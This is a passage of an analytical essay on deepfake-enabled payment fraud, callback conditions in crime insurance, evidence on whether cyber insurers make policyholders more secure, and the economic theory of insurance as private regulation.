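Barrington, Cooper and Farid, in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), tested two skills that matter on a phone call. The first was judging whether two recordings were of the same person. When one recording was real and the other was its AI clone, participants judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. The second was judging whether a voice was real or AI-generated. Participants correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

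The 80% figure is closer to the clerk's problem, because a clerk on the phone is wondering whether the voice is the boss's, not whether it is synthetic. An employee who has worked with the boss for years might do better than a stranger in an experiment. But the participants knew they were there to judge voices, had no deadline and weren't afraid of annoying anybody.

In an earlier study, *Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray, Davies and colleagues played real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73% of the time. Listening to examples of fakes beforehand improved this only slightly. Voice software has improved since, but the difference between 73% and 60% doesn't prove that clones have become harder to detect, because the two teams used different recordings and tasks.

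Ojha also cites a finding that people could tell AI-generated faces from real ones with 62% accuracy. That figure matches the result of an experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, *Testing Human Ability to Detect 'Deepfake' Images of Human Faces* (2023), which also tested whether advice helps. They showed 280 people 20 faces each, drawn from 50 real and 50 AI-generated images. Some participants got no help, and the others got one of three kinds of assistance, none of which significantly improved accuracy. Participants were confident in their answers whether or not they were right, and for one image in five, most answers were wrong.

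The study used still photographs, so it can't show whether blinking or lip movements would reveal a fake video. But advice to look for such signs soon becomes outdated because developers fix visible flaws. An employee who has learned to look for odd blinking may then trust a newer fake more because the person in it blinks normally.

Diel, Lalgi, Schröter and colleagues pooled 56 papers in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024). Across sound, images, video and text, people averaged about 55% accuracy, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

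Adding a second listener helps less than one might hope, because a very good voice clone will tend to fool both people. If each had a 60% chance of spotting the clone and they judged independently, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their mistakes tend to coincide, that chance could be close to 40%.

False alarms are also a problem. If a finance team got 1,000 genuine calls about payments for every fake one, and staff wrongly suspected one genuine call in ten, they would raise 100 false alarms for each fake and would probably soon stop raising them. A callback rule avoids this because it applies to every request above a set amount, so staff don't have to decide whether to challenge a caller who sounds like their boss.

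### Whether training changes behaviour

Six of the eight forms ask about staff training. The largest trials have tested training against phishing emails, where a company can send staff harmless fakes and count who clicks.

Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues ran an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Those who clicked on a bad link got one of several kinds of short lesson, or no lesson if they were in the control group. The trained groups failed later tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

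This is partly because few people read the lessons, and most closed the page within a minute. Employees who completed an interactive lesson did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The topic of the phishing email affected click rates far more than the training did. Under 2% clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

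In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. They found that simulated phishing combined with voluntary lessons could make employees more likely to fall for later phishing emails. Warnings on suspicious emails helped, and so did a button for reporting them.

Ojha's article gives a much more optimistic figure, that training programmes can reduce the risk from employee mistakes by 83%. Coalition sells such training, and a figure like that could come from comparing the same staff before and after a course, without a control group. The randomised trials are better evidence, but they are about email links. Clicking a link takes a second, whereas a large transfer takes several steps and gives the employee time to think. Training might work better for payments, particularly if it teaches one rule ("ring the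 number in our system") instead of a skill that people are bad at, but these trials didn't test that.

### What supports the callback

The insurers that ask for callbacks don't say, in these forms or in Ojha's advice, how many frauds callbacks stop, and neither workplace trial measured them. The evidence for callbacks is strong reasoning about how the deception works, along with individual frauds, which are a skewed sample. When a callback works, the company keeps its money and has nothing to claim for, so nearly all the callbacks in court records went to the wrong number or were not answered.

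The reasoning also leaves out whether people make the call. A rule that would stop 99% of frauds if everyone followed it might stop half of them in an office where staff fear that ringing the chief executive to check would cause offence. Insurers could compare claims from companies that tick the callback box with claims from those that don't, but the companies that tick it are probably more careful in other ways, and some of them aren't telling the truth. A better test would copy the phishing trials. A company could send staged requests for new bank details to randomly chosen finance teams, some of which had a new callback procedure, and count how many rang the number on file before changing anything.

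### The argument over strict conditions

Policyholders object that a strict verification condition excludes many of the losses they bought social engineering cover for, because employees who are fooled often didn't verify the request.

Suppose thieves make 100 attempts that are good enough to fool an employee. Staff make the callback in 95 cases, which stops 94 of the frauds, and skip it in the other five. A policy that requires a callback on the payment itself covers only one of the company's six losses, the one where staff made the call and it failed. The better callbacks work, the larger the share of the remaining losses that come from skipped calls, and the less the cover is worth to a company that makes nearly every call.

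Insurers answer that the company might stop enforcing the rule if it knew its insurer would pay either way, a problem known as moral hazard. If the company called back on 80 of every 100 attempts instead of 95, it would suffer about 21 losses instead of six, and the insurer would need to charge every customer more than three times as much to cover claims. A phone call costs almost nothing, so the insurer can reasonably say it isn't asking for much. Hartford made a version of this argument to the Seventh Circuit.

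Moral hazard is a more convincing worry about managers than about clerks. A clerk who skips a callback probably hasn't read the policy and is more worried about being blamed than about the retention. The company also usually keeps a large stake, since it bears the retention and everything above a low sublimit. Managers decide whether the company has a callback rule, whether its records hold correct phone numbers, and whether a junior employee can safely delay an order from the top. Requiring the company to have a working procedure gives them a reason to get these things right. Voiding cover whenever one clerk slips adds little to that incentive and removes much of the insurance.

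The insurer still needs to distinguish a slip from a procedure that exists only on paper. This is the best argument for the stricter condition, because a missed call is easier to prove than a lax culture. Call records would partly solve the problem. If a company can show that it made the previous 200 callbacks before missing one, the insurer has good evidence that the procedure was real.

Insurers can also pay less, rather than nothing, when a policyholder skips the callback. The Minnesota cities' pool comes close to this, with a standard limit of $50,000 and a limit of $250,000 for verified requests. Coalition's 2019 offer on email logins was similar. Ignoring the retention, a policy with the pool's limits would have paid $50,000 of the $190,000 Teams loss, because nobody checked the payment properly, while a strict callback condition would have paid nothing. The company would still have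 lost $140,000, so it would have had a strong financial reason to make the call next time.

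## Whether insurers have made policyholders more secure

A strict callback condition is easier to defend if conditions like it have made companies safer. Some scholars think insurers do make companies safer, and describe them as private regulators that do by contract what a safety agency does by law.

That description fits only if an insurer requires a precaution, checks that the customer takes it, can penalise a customer that doesn't, and losses fall as a result. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets a demanding standard for the last condition, which is that insurance must reduce harm compared with having no insurance, despite the moral hazard it creates. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but this standard makes the insurers' case harder to prove.

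Falling claims at one insurer don't show that its policyholders have become more secure. Suppose an insurer has 900 careful customers with a 1% chance of a claim each year and 100 careless ones with a 5% chance. It expects 14 claims. If it refuses to renew the careless 100, it expects nine, and its claim rate falls from 1.4% to 1.0% even though no company has become safer. The 100 companies still suffer attacks and now pay for the losses themselves.

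### The tightening after 2019

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the reasoning was that insurers could see from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for them, and update their terms every year, while a government might take years to pass one rule.

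The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded in 2021 that insurance had improved security practice less than policymakers and businesses had hoped.

Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more expensive from 2019. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the rise surprised insurers and led to large premium increases. Insurers also became more selective. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by Marsh McLennan, which owns the broker Marsh, says some organisations found it nearly impossible to buy cover. Marsh drew up a list of 12 security controls, including multi-factor login and tested backups, and insurers were more likely to turn down a company that lacked any of them.

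Insurers have refused to cover organizations with weak security, and they still do. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an international association of insurers, mentions an airport that Allianz declined to insure because it had weak backups and no multi-factor login for remote access.

Companies say they have spent more on security to get insurance. Pain and Romanosky cite a Delinea survey in which about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and a Sophos survey in which 76% had spent more on security to apply for cover. Delinea and Sophos both sell security products, and a purchase doesn't show that a company installed the product properly.

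Insurers were much worse at checking. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor login and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Travelers alleged something similar about International Control Services, which it found out only after the ransomware attack.

It is also unclear whether the tightening reduced losses. Claims at Coalition were about as frequent in 2025 as in 2022, which might mean the new requirements offset a growing threat, or that they made little difference. Insurers' figures aren't enough to tell which, because they leave out the companies that insurers turned away.

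### Whether the required controls prevent claims

Marsh McLennan tried to find out which controls matter by matching companies' answers to its security questionnaire with its American claims and incident reports from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question it calculated

signal strength = (chance of an incident if the answer was no) ÷ (chance of an incident if the answer was yes).

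A score of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident. Tools that automatically enforce secure settings on a company's computers had the highest score, 5.58. Fixing serious software flaws within seven days scored 2.19, and running phishing tests on staff at least once a year scored 1.76.

The scores show which companies had fewer incidents, but not whether the controls were the reason. Requiring multi-factor login for administrators' accounts scored 0.85, which means companies that did so were about 18% more likely to have an incident. An extra login step is very unlikely to attract criminals. More likely, the companies requiring it differed in other ways, perhaps by being larger and more tempting to attack.

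The same problem could inflate a high score. Phishing tests scored 1.76, whereas training reduced failures by only 1.7 percentage points in a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. The trial measured clicks, not claims, but a likely reason for the gap is that companies organised enough to test their staff also manage the rest of their security better.

The 5.58 score also depends on comparing the 96% of companies in the same data that already had the tools with the 4% that did not. A few extra incidents in such a small group would change the score a lot.

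Marsh McLennan found that multi-factor login scored 1.44 when a company used it for remote access, administrators and its most sensitive data together. This fits the usual security advice that a partial defence leaves attackers a way in, and it supports insurers that ask where a company uses multi-factor login, not just whether it does.

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), an update to the research, reports that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a "material" cyber event. Rehearsing can't keep an intruder out, but it might stop a small break-in from becoming a material one. Careful companies also tend to rehearse, so the rehearsals may not explain the whole difference.

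Insurers deserve credit for an effective control only if companies would not have adopted it anyway. Customers and regulators were pushing for multi-factor login in the same years as insurers, and news of other companies' disasters added to the pressure.

### Comparing insured and uninsured companies

The most direct way to measure the effect of insurance is to compare companies that have it with companies that don't. The simplest comparison makes insurance look harmful. Oyima-Antseleve (2023) used security ratings for about 1,500 listed American companies from October 2022 to October 2023 in a working paper, *Ahead of the Breach*. The ratings come from SecurityScorecard, which grades companies from A to F on weaknesses visible from outside. Companies with cyber insurance looked riskier and suffered more attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that they were using insurance as a substitute for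 better defences.

The figures may reflect companies neglecting security after buying cover, or companies that already knew they were in danger being keener to buy it. A single year of ratings provides little information about the same company's security before it was insured.

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen had better data for separating these explanations, and Pain and Romanosky report the results. Ning combined one large broker's American sales from 2019 to 2022 with incident records, outside security ratings and companies' survey answers. Riskier companies were more likely to buy insurance, and those planning to apply had often just had an incident or seen their security rating fall. But Ning found no sign that companies became riskier after buying, which favours the explanation that worried companies seek out insurance.

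Ning's results are less favourable on how insurers choose and charge their customers. A company's own survey answers helped predict whether it got cover, but its outside rating did not, even though such ratings are somewhat predictive of incidents. The ratings also had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers limited their exposure mostly by capping cover, particularly for large companies, much as they do with social engineering sublimits.

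A company that improves its security recovers little of the cost through a lower premium. Pain and Romanosky give an example in which a company would have to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that pays at most $100,000. They add that only large insurers may have had access to the ratings, and that insurers need time to learn how far to trust them.

Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026), also produced with the University of St. Gallen, uses more than ten years of records to track Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion before and after they bought cyber insurance. The researchers matched buyers with non-buyers whose ransomware risk had followed a similar path before the purchase, adjusted for size, industry and location, and compared the two groups afterward. They found no evidence that buying insurance made a ransomware attack more likely.

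Marsh wanted to reassure customers who feared that insurance would make them a target. Buyers had to meet an insurer's security requirements, at least in the later years. If those requirements worked well, buyers' risk should have dropped below that of similar non-buyers, but Marsh does not report such a drop.

This finding has limits. Ransomware attacks are rare enough that the study could have failed to detect a modest benefit. It also assumes that clients used only one broker, so it would count a company that bought cover elsewhere as uninsured. Companies without cyber insurance have less reason to tell their broker about an attack, which would make them look safer than they were and could hide a benefit. The study measures how often attacks happened, not how much they cost, so it would also miss any help insurers gave in limiting the damage.

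Both St. Gallen studies rely on a large broker's records, so they may not be independent of each other. Together they make it less likely that insurance has made companies careless, but they don't show that it has made them safer.

### Symbolic regulation

Some researchers go further and think insurers' security work is largely for show. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), Talesh uses interviews, observation and industry documents to argue that insurers have in practice become regulators, but "symbolic" ones. Talesh argues that insurers and the security companies they work with sell technical tools that reassure customers and the public without improving security much, and that government agencies then defer to insurers' practices with no evidence that they work.

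Talesh's method is good for showing how the industry presents itself and how agencies came to trust it, but less suited to measuring breaches. Breaches have continued, but they might have been more common without insurers.

Schwarcz and Wolff reach a similar conclusion from the history of the market. They say most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry because judging its security is too hard, which signals to companies that their precautions don't matter. Ning's finding on premiums supports this. However, insurers can also influence companies by refusing to sell them a policy until they turn on multi-factor login, as many insurers did after 2019. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require controls, but doubt that insurers know which ones matter or can make sure companies maintain them.

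Insurers have also found it hard to learn from their own claims. Lawyers for people whose data was stolen can sometimes obtain a report on the breach, so insurers may avoid collecting details that could be used against their customers. Pain and Romanosky describe the same caution among specialists who respond to breaches, some of whom avoid writing formal reports. An insurer that doesn't know how the criminals got in can't tell which precaution would have stopped them.

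Payment fraud may be easier to learn from, because a company that loses only its own money has less to fear from lawsuits and has to explain the fraud to prove its claim. An insurer's files should often show whether anyone called back to verify the payment request and which number they used.

Pain and Romanosky, whose publisher represents insurers, are more hopeful. In March 2024, for instance, insurers warned policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it, which could have prevented some ransomware attacks. But in one survey they cite, 32.5% of respondents didn't know their policy came with any free help of this kind. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), an explainer from Tufts University's Fletcher School, also credits cyber insurers with giving better security advice as they gained experience of incidents.

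### How far insurers can reach into payment fraud

Insurers do require precautions against deepfake fraud and can penalise a company that skips them, but they can rarely check before a loss.

None of the comparisons above tests whether these precautions have reduced payment fraud. Marsh's study covers only ransomware, and outside ratings can't detect a missing callback rule. Coalition's funds transfer claims became less frequent in 2025, but there is no matching figure for uninsured companies.

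An insurer's requirements also bind only its own customers. A fraud like the Teams call depends on the maker of the voice or video software, the thief who uses it, and the bank that receives the money, and none of them is a party to the victim's policy.

Insurers have almost no influence over the makers of cloning tools. After paying a claim, an insurer could in theory sue the maker, but it would have to find out which tool an unidentified thief had used and persuade a court that the maker owed the victim a duty. An insurer selling liability cover to a voice-cloning company would have more influence, because it could, for example, require the company to get proof of a speaker's consent before copying a voice. But many insurers are now preparing to exclude generative AI from liability policies.

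*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States and says it is "regulating by withdrawal". Withdrawing coverage can discourage an activity, but it provides no guidance on how to do it more safely.

### Suing the bank

Insurers can put pressure on banks by suing them to recover the claims they have paid. When an insurer pays a claim, it normally takes over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation).

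Arch and At-Bay, which had insured a New Jersey packing company and its parent, sued Bank of America in New Jersey federal court on 1 July 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Insurers allege Bank of America cleared $1M in flagged transfers*). They want to recover the full $1,036,424.06 they had paid, $938,237.59 of it from Arch and $98,186.47 from At-Bay.

According to the complaint, the company's accounting manager had taken a call a year earlier from someone who claimed to work for the bank and to be arranging a wire transfer for an executive. The manager said nobody had authorised the transfer, and the caller promised to report it as fraud. Fraud alerts appeared on the company's accounts the next day, and employees marked each transaction as fraudulent in the bank's alert system, but wires and several batches of other electronic payments still went through. No court has ruled on these allegations, and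 Romero's account doesn't mention AI.

The most promising of the insurers' thirteen claims are probably those under New Jersey's version of Article 4A. That law can require a bank to refund a payment its customer never authorised, and courts applying it consider whether the bank followed "commercially reasonable" security procedures. The claims under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act look harder to win, because that law mainly protects consumers' accounts. Courts also often reject ordinary negligence claims about a transfer that Article 4A already covers.

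If the insurers win, banks will have a stronger reason to stop payments that customers have flagged, but that wouldn't help with most deepfake frauds. An insurer that takes over its customer's rights can make only the claims the customer could have made. In the Teams claim an authorised employee ordered the transfer, so the insurer would have had as little chance against the bank as the company did. A suit like this one is more useful when thieves deceive the bank directly.

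Suing is also a slow way to change a bank's behaviour. The insurers sued a year after the fraud, the bank may settle without admitting anything, and $1 million is a small sum for Bank of America.

### Whether security checklists work for AI harms

Companies that use AI face risks other than fraud, and insurers might try to manage those with their existing questionnaires. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help underwriters price AI risk, tested how well this would work by examining 357 AI incidents reported publicly between about April 2025 and March 2026, using sources such as the AI Incident Database. Kenneally recorded each incident's type of risk and severity, then judged whether any standard cybersecurity precaution would have prevented or substantially reduced the harm.

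Hinton reports that existing precautions would not have helped in 329 of the 357 incidents (92%). In the other 28, they would have helped but not fully prevented the incident.

This percentage is less surprising than it sounds, because many AI harms happen without an intruder, while the system is working as its owner set it up. Multi-factor login and software updates help keep intruders out, but they do nothing when a lawyer's own AI tool invents a court case and the lawyer cites it.

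The count relies on public databases, which collect incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, so it may include too many embarrassing chatbot errors and too few attacks that companies kept quiet. Each incident counts once, whatever it cost. Deciding whether a precaution "would have helped" takes judgement, and someone else might have decided some cases differently. Kenneally had argued in an earlier paper, *Artificial Insurance*, that existing insurance was a poor match for AI risks, and has a business interest in that view.

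The 92% could be misleading for deepfake fraud. The precautions Kenneally names are multi-factor login, software updates and tools that look for malicious activity on a company's devices. If the list left out callbacks, a deepfake payment fraud would count as one that no standard precaution could have stopped, even if a callback would have stopped it. The questions on crime insurance forms should therefore still be useful against AI impersonation. The study is better evidence against reusing a cyber questionnaire for a company whose own AI gives bad advice or discriminates against job applicants.

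### Direct rules in New York and Britain

Governments can also impose precautions directly. New York's cybersecurity regulation, in force since 2017, applies to banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other businesses licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. It requires yearly staff training that covers social engineering, and since November 2025 it has required multi-factor login for nearly everyone who uses a company's systems. Each year, a company's most senior executive and its head of security must certify that it complied or report where it didn't. Small firms are exempt from parts of the regulation.

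The department can inspect a company and fine it without waiting for a loss, whereas an insurer usually looks closely only after a claim. In October 2024 it published guidance on AI that advises companies to train staff to verify unexpected requests to transfer money, including those made by phone or video, but the guidance creates no new duties. The regulation doesn't require a callback before a payment, and it doesn't cover a manufacturer or an engineering firm such as Arup unless the firm holds a financial licence.

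Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. If a cloned voice persuades a three-person business to send £60,000 to a thief's British account, the business's bank refunds the money, less an excess of up to £100, and recovers half from the thief's bank. This gives the thief's bank a reason to check more carefully who opens accounts with it, an incentive that American crime insurers can't easily create.

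The rule protects individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet, and charities with an annual income under £1 million. It doesn't cover payments sent abroad. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable, so customers still have some reason to be careful. Banks pay for the frauds they miss, and the rule lets them choose whichever precautions work best.

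| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback condition in a crime policy | The policyholder | A check on each payment request the condition covers | The insurer can refuse the claim |
| New York financial cybersecurity regulation | Financial companies licensed by the state | Multi-factor login, staff training, yearly certification | Fines |
| British reimbursement rule | Payment firms in Britain | Refunds to individuals, very small businesses and small charities | Action by the payments regulator |
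| California's S.B. 53 | Large AI companies | Reports on risks and safeguards | Up to $1 million a violation |

California's law comes closest to reaching the makers of AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) contrast it with an earlier bill that would have made AI companies liable for harm. The California law is aimed at developers of the largest models, so a firm that sells only voice-cloning software would normally fall outside it.

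None of the three public rules would have entitled the company in the Teams case to repayment or required it to check the payment. Of the four rules, only the insurer's condition requires an ordinary business to call a known number before it sends money, and it applies only to businesses that have bought the cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports of AI harms and audits of AI systems early, instead of waiting for insurers to gather the data. They point out that Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. A similar duty for payment fraud could help insurers and regulators, particularly if companies had to report whether anyone called back to verify the payment request.

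## When insurance reduces harm: the economic theory

The studies of cyber insurance haven't established whether cover makes companies safer. Economic theory can't establish that either, but it does suggest when insurance should reduce harm, make little difference or even increase harm. The effect depends largely on what share of a loss falls on the party that could have prevented it, and on how much of that party's behaviour the insurer can see.

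### What the insurer can see

Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, gives a simple example of moral hazard. Someone has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 harm and would have to pay for it. A $1,000 precaution cuts the chance to 7%. That lowers the expected harm by $3,000, so the precaution is worth taking.

If the insurer can see whether the customer has taken the precaution, it charges $7,000 for full cover with it and $10,000 without it. The customer spends $1,000 on the precaution to save $3,000 on the premium, so insurance does not weaken the incentive to take it.

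If the insurer can't see whether the customer takes the precaution, a fully insured customer has no reason to spend the $1,000, and the insurer, expecting this, charges $10,000. The customer may do better by buying only $60,000 of cover. It would then bear the other $40,000 itself, so the precaution would save it 3% of $40,000, or $1,200, which is slightly more than the precaution costs. The insurer can therefore expect the customer to take the precaution and charge 7% of $60,000, or $4,200. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys the later theory and finds the same general result, that moral hazard leads to cover for less than the full loss. Retentions and sublimits in crime policies also leave the customer bearing part of the loss, whatever other reasons insurers have for them.

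Sometimes an insurer can check whether a customer took a precaution only after a loss. Shavell notes that refusing claims from customers who skipped an agreed precaution also gives customers the right incentive. That is the economic argument for a callback condition.

Shavell's argument also sets a limit on such conditions. A firm can't fully control its employees, so it would want a policy that covers their slips. It would want its own deliberate choices excluded, because covering them would add more to the premium than avoiding them would cost. Shavell suggests that when a clause is unclear, courts should consider how much control the insured had. Shavell was writing about liability insurance, but the reasoning also applies to crime cover. It supports treating a company with no callback procedure differently from one whose clerk missed a callback.

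### The case that insurers can regulate

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurance can reduce moral hazard instead of creating it. Once an insurer has collected the premium, it gains from every covered loss that the customer avoids. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and take customers from its rivals. Insurers often know more than their customers about what works, because they see thousands of claims while a typical homeowner has never had a fire.

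Insurers can charge customers for the extra risk of skipping a precaution, which regulators seldom can. A law usually requires everyone to take the precaution, including those for whom it costs more than it saves. Pricing lets each customer choose, so those who can take the precaution cheaply do so and the rest pay higher premiums.

Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of fuel storage tanks. After a change in the law forced American tank owners to move from government cleanup funds to private insurance, insurers charged according to each owner's risk and record, and accidents fell by more than 20%. They cite an estimate that Michigan alone avoided 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved $400 million in cleanup costs.

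Insurers can also pay for safety that no single customer would buy. One example, from a condensed version of the article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It deters thieves generally, so much of the benefit goes to other car owners and people buy too few. An insurer with many customers captures more of that benefit and may offer a discount for installing one, often 20%. American car insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings.

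The condensed version also defends post-loss underwriting, which policyholders' lawyers criticise. Checking only those who claim, and rescinding the policies of those who misstated something material, costs much less than checking every applicant and still gives applicants a reason to be honest. It accepts that some insurers will write vague questions to create an excuse for refusing claims, and leaves it to courts to punish them.

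Ben-Shahar and Logue don't claim that insurers always do better than governments. "The profit motive is not a panacea", they write.

### The case against

In 2022, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the best-known reply to the idea that insurers substitute for safety regulators, which they call the "regulation thesis." They think its supporters use the wrong baseline. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care, and insurers then use deductibles, conditions and prices to restore some of it. An insurer that restores most of the lost care still leaves people no safer than they would have been without insurance.

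The fuel tank example is open to this objection because it compares two kinds of insurance. It is good evidence that insurance works better when premiums depend on precautions, but it can't show that insured tanks leak less than uninsured ones would.

Trout says that Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible as simply an absence of insurance, so the insurer deserves no credit for the care the deductible produces. Trout answers that people don't respond to cover in proportion to its size, and a small deductible can change behaviour a lot. That is a fair point about policy design, but it doesn't answer the objection about the baseline, because someone with no insurance bears the whole loss.

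Competition can also work against safety. Insurers sometimes underprice a risk to win customers, and when one insurer pays for research, its rivals may use the results for free. Crash testing is an exception because car insurers cooperated.

The most serious failure happens in liability insurance, where the insurer pays only if somebody successfully claims against its customer. The insurer can therefore save money by making accidents rarer or by making lawsuits harder to win. Trout cites research by Talesh on insurance against employees' lawsuits, which found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid being sued over discrimination. Trout also cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence in traffic deaths that car insurance creates moral hazard. Crime insurers have less room to save money through legal manoeuvres because the loss they cover is the stolen money itself.

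Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven things insurers do that resemble regulation, including risk-based pricing, research and dealings with public regulators. Hardly anyone disputes that insurers do these things or that these activities sometimes reduce harm. People disagree about how often the result is better than having no insurance, which depends on how careful people would have been without it.

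### When a firm can't pay for the harm it causes

Some firms are careless without insurance because they could never pay for the damage they might do. Economists call these firms judgment-proof. Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* describes the courts' mixed feelings about insuring such defendants, since insurance makes them better able to pay their victims but may also make them worry less about liability.

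An example with invented numbers shows both effects. A firm with $200 million in assets could cause other people a $1 billion loss, for which it would be fully liable. The chance of this loss is 2% a year, or 1% if the firm spends $5 million a year on a precaution.

Without the precaution, the expected yearly cost to society is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million. With it, the cost is $5 million plus 1% of $1 billion, or $15 million, so the firm should take the precaution.

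But the firm can't lose more than its $200 million. Without the precaution, its expected loss is 2% of that, or $4 million. With the precaution, it pays $5 million and still has an expected loss of $2 million, for a total of $7 million. So it skips the precaution, and its potential victims bear the other $16 million of expected harm.

Now suppose the firm has full cover and, for simplicity, the insurer charges a premium equal to expected claims. If the insurer can observe the precaution, the premium is $20 million without it and $10 million with it, so taking it saves the firm $5 million overall. If the insurer charges a flat $20 million, the precaution only adds to the firm's costs.

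| Yearly expected cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $20 million | $15 million | The precaution is worthwhile |
| To the uninsured firm | $4 million | $7 million | The firm skips it |
| To the firm with full cover, priced on the precaution | $20 million | $15 million | The firm takes it |
| To the firm with full cover at a flat premium | $20 million | $25 million | The firm skips it |

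The firm would not buy the cover that makes it careful, because full cover and the precaution together cost $15 million a year, while uninsured it expects to lose only $4 million. Only the last $200 million of cover would protect the firm's own assets, since with $800 million or less the remaining claims would still take everything it owns. So the law would have to require the cover. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental liability that judgment-proof firms do behave this way and that compulsory insurance can help.

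Partial cover can be enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the firm. The precaution cuts the chance of a loss by one percentage point, so it pays for itself once the firm's assets and cover together exceed $500 million. This firm would need a policy of just over $300 million, provided the insurer based the premium on whether the firm took the precaution.

Compulsory cover can also backfire. Suppose a cheaper precaution had the same effect for $1 million. An uninsured firm would take it, because it would cut the firm's expected loss by $2 million. With full cover at a flat premium, the firm would save nothing by taking the precaution, so it would stop. Shavell concludes that if insurers can't observe care, requiring full cover makes the problem of careless firms worse, and forbidding cover may be the better policy.

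Requiring full cover can reduce risky activity even if the insurer cannot observe the firm's precautions, as long as it can see how much risky business the firm does. Suppose the firm earns $12 million a year from the activity before any of these costs. Without insurance, it expects to keep $8 million, so it carries on. But even with the precaution, the activity costs society $15 million a year, more than it earns. If the firm had to pay for full cover, it would scale back or close.

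However, care costs a judgment-proof firm slightly less than it appears to, because if the firm goes bankrupt, any money it didn't spend on precautions goes to its victims. Here the saving is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000 a year, which is too small to change the result. The effect matters only when accidents are fairly likely.

### Trout's two-step test

Trout tries to turn these arguments into a general test of when insurance reduces harm. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would gain from laws requiring AI insurance, though Trout says the company did not fund the research.

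How much insurance can reduce harm depends first on how far firms fall short of the right level of care. If they are already careful enough, an insurer can only weaken their incentives. Trout calls a shortfall a distortion, and being judgment-proof is only one kind. Competition can discourage safety research when a firm must pay for the research up front and rivals can copy the results. An unprofitable firm close to failing may cut safety spending to survive. Firms may also take less care because they expect a government bailout. Managers tend to ignore very rare disasters, partly because they may hold the job for only a few years.

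Trout expects larger distortions when a firm's accidents hurt outsiders. A firm that sells dangerous products can lose customers, so it has a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. A leaking factory doesn't face that pressure from people downstream who aren't its customers.

The second step is to ask whether insurers will put in enough effort to outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout thinks this depends on four things:

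- **The policyholder.** Insurers do more for large commercial customers, because inspecting thousands of small ones costs too much. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.
- **The risk.** Insurers struggle when the law or the technology changes quickly, when claims arrive decades after the mistake, as with asbestos, or when criminals cause the losses. Clear, strict liability helps because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.
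- **The insurer.** Specialists and insurers owned by their policyholders have the best records.
- **The market.** Competition can push insurers to work harder or to underprice. A market with few insurers makes it easier for each to keep the benefit of its own research.

Some evidence fits the theory. Trout reports that insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes increased pollution or reduced it only weakly, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills appears to have reduced those disasters. In another study, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average and then became 30% safer.

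The test's weakness is its flexibility. Trout's distortions can push care up as well as down, and Trout doesn't try to measure them. After the fact, someone could attribute a success to a large, unnoticed distortion and a failure to an insurer that made too little effort. To test the idea fairly, a researcher has to estimate the size of the distortion before looking at what insurance did.

### Applying the test to a fraud victim

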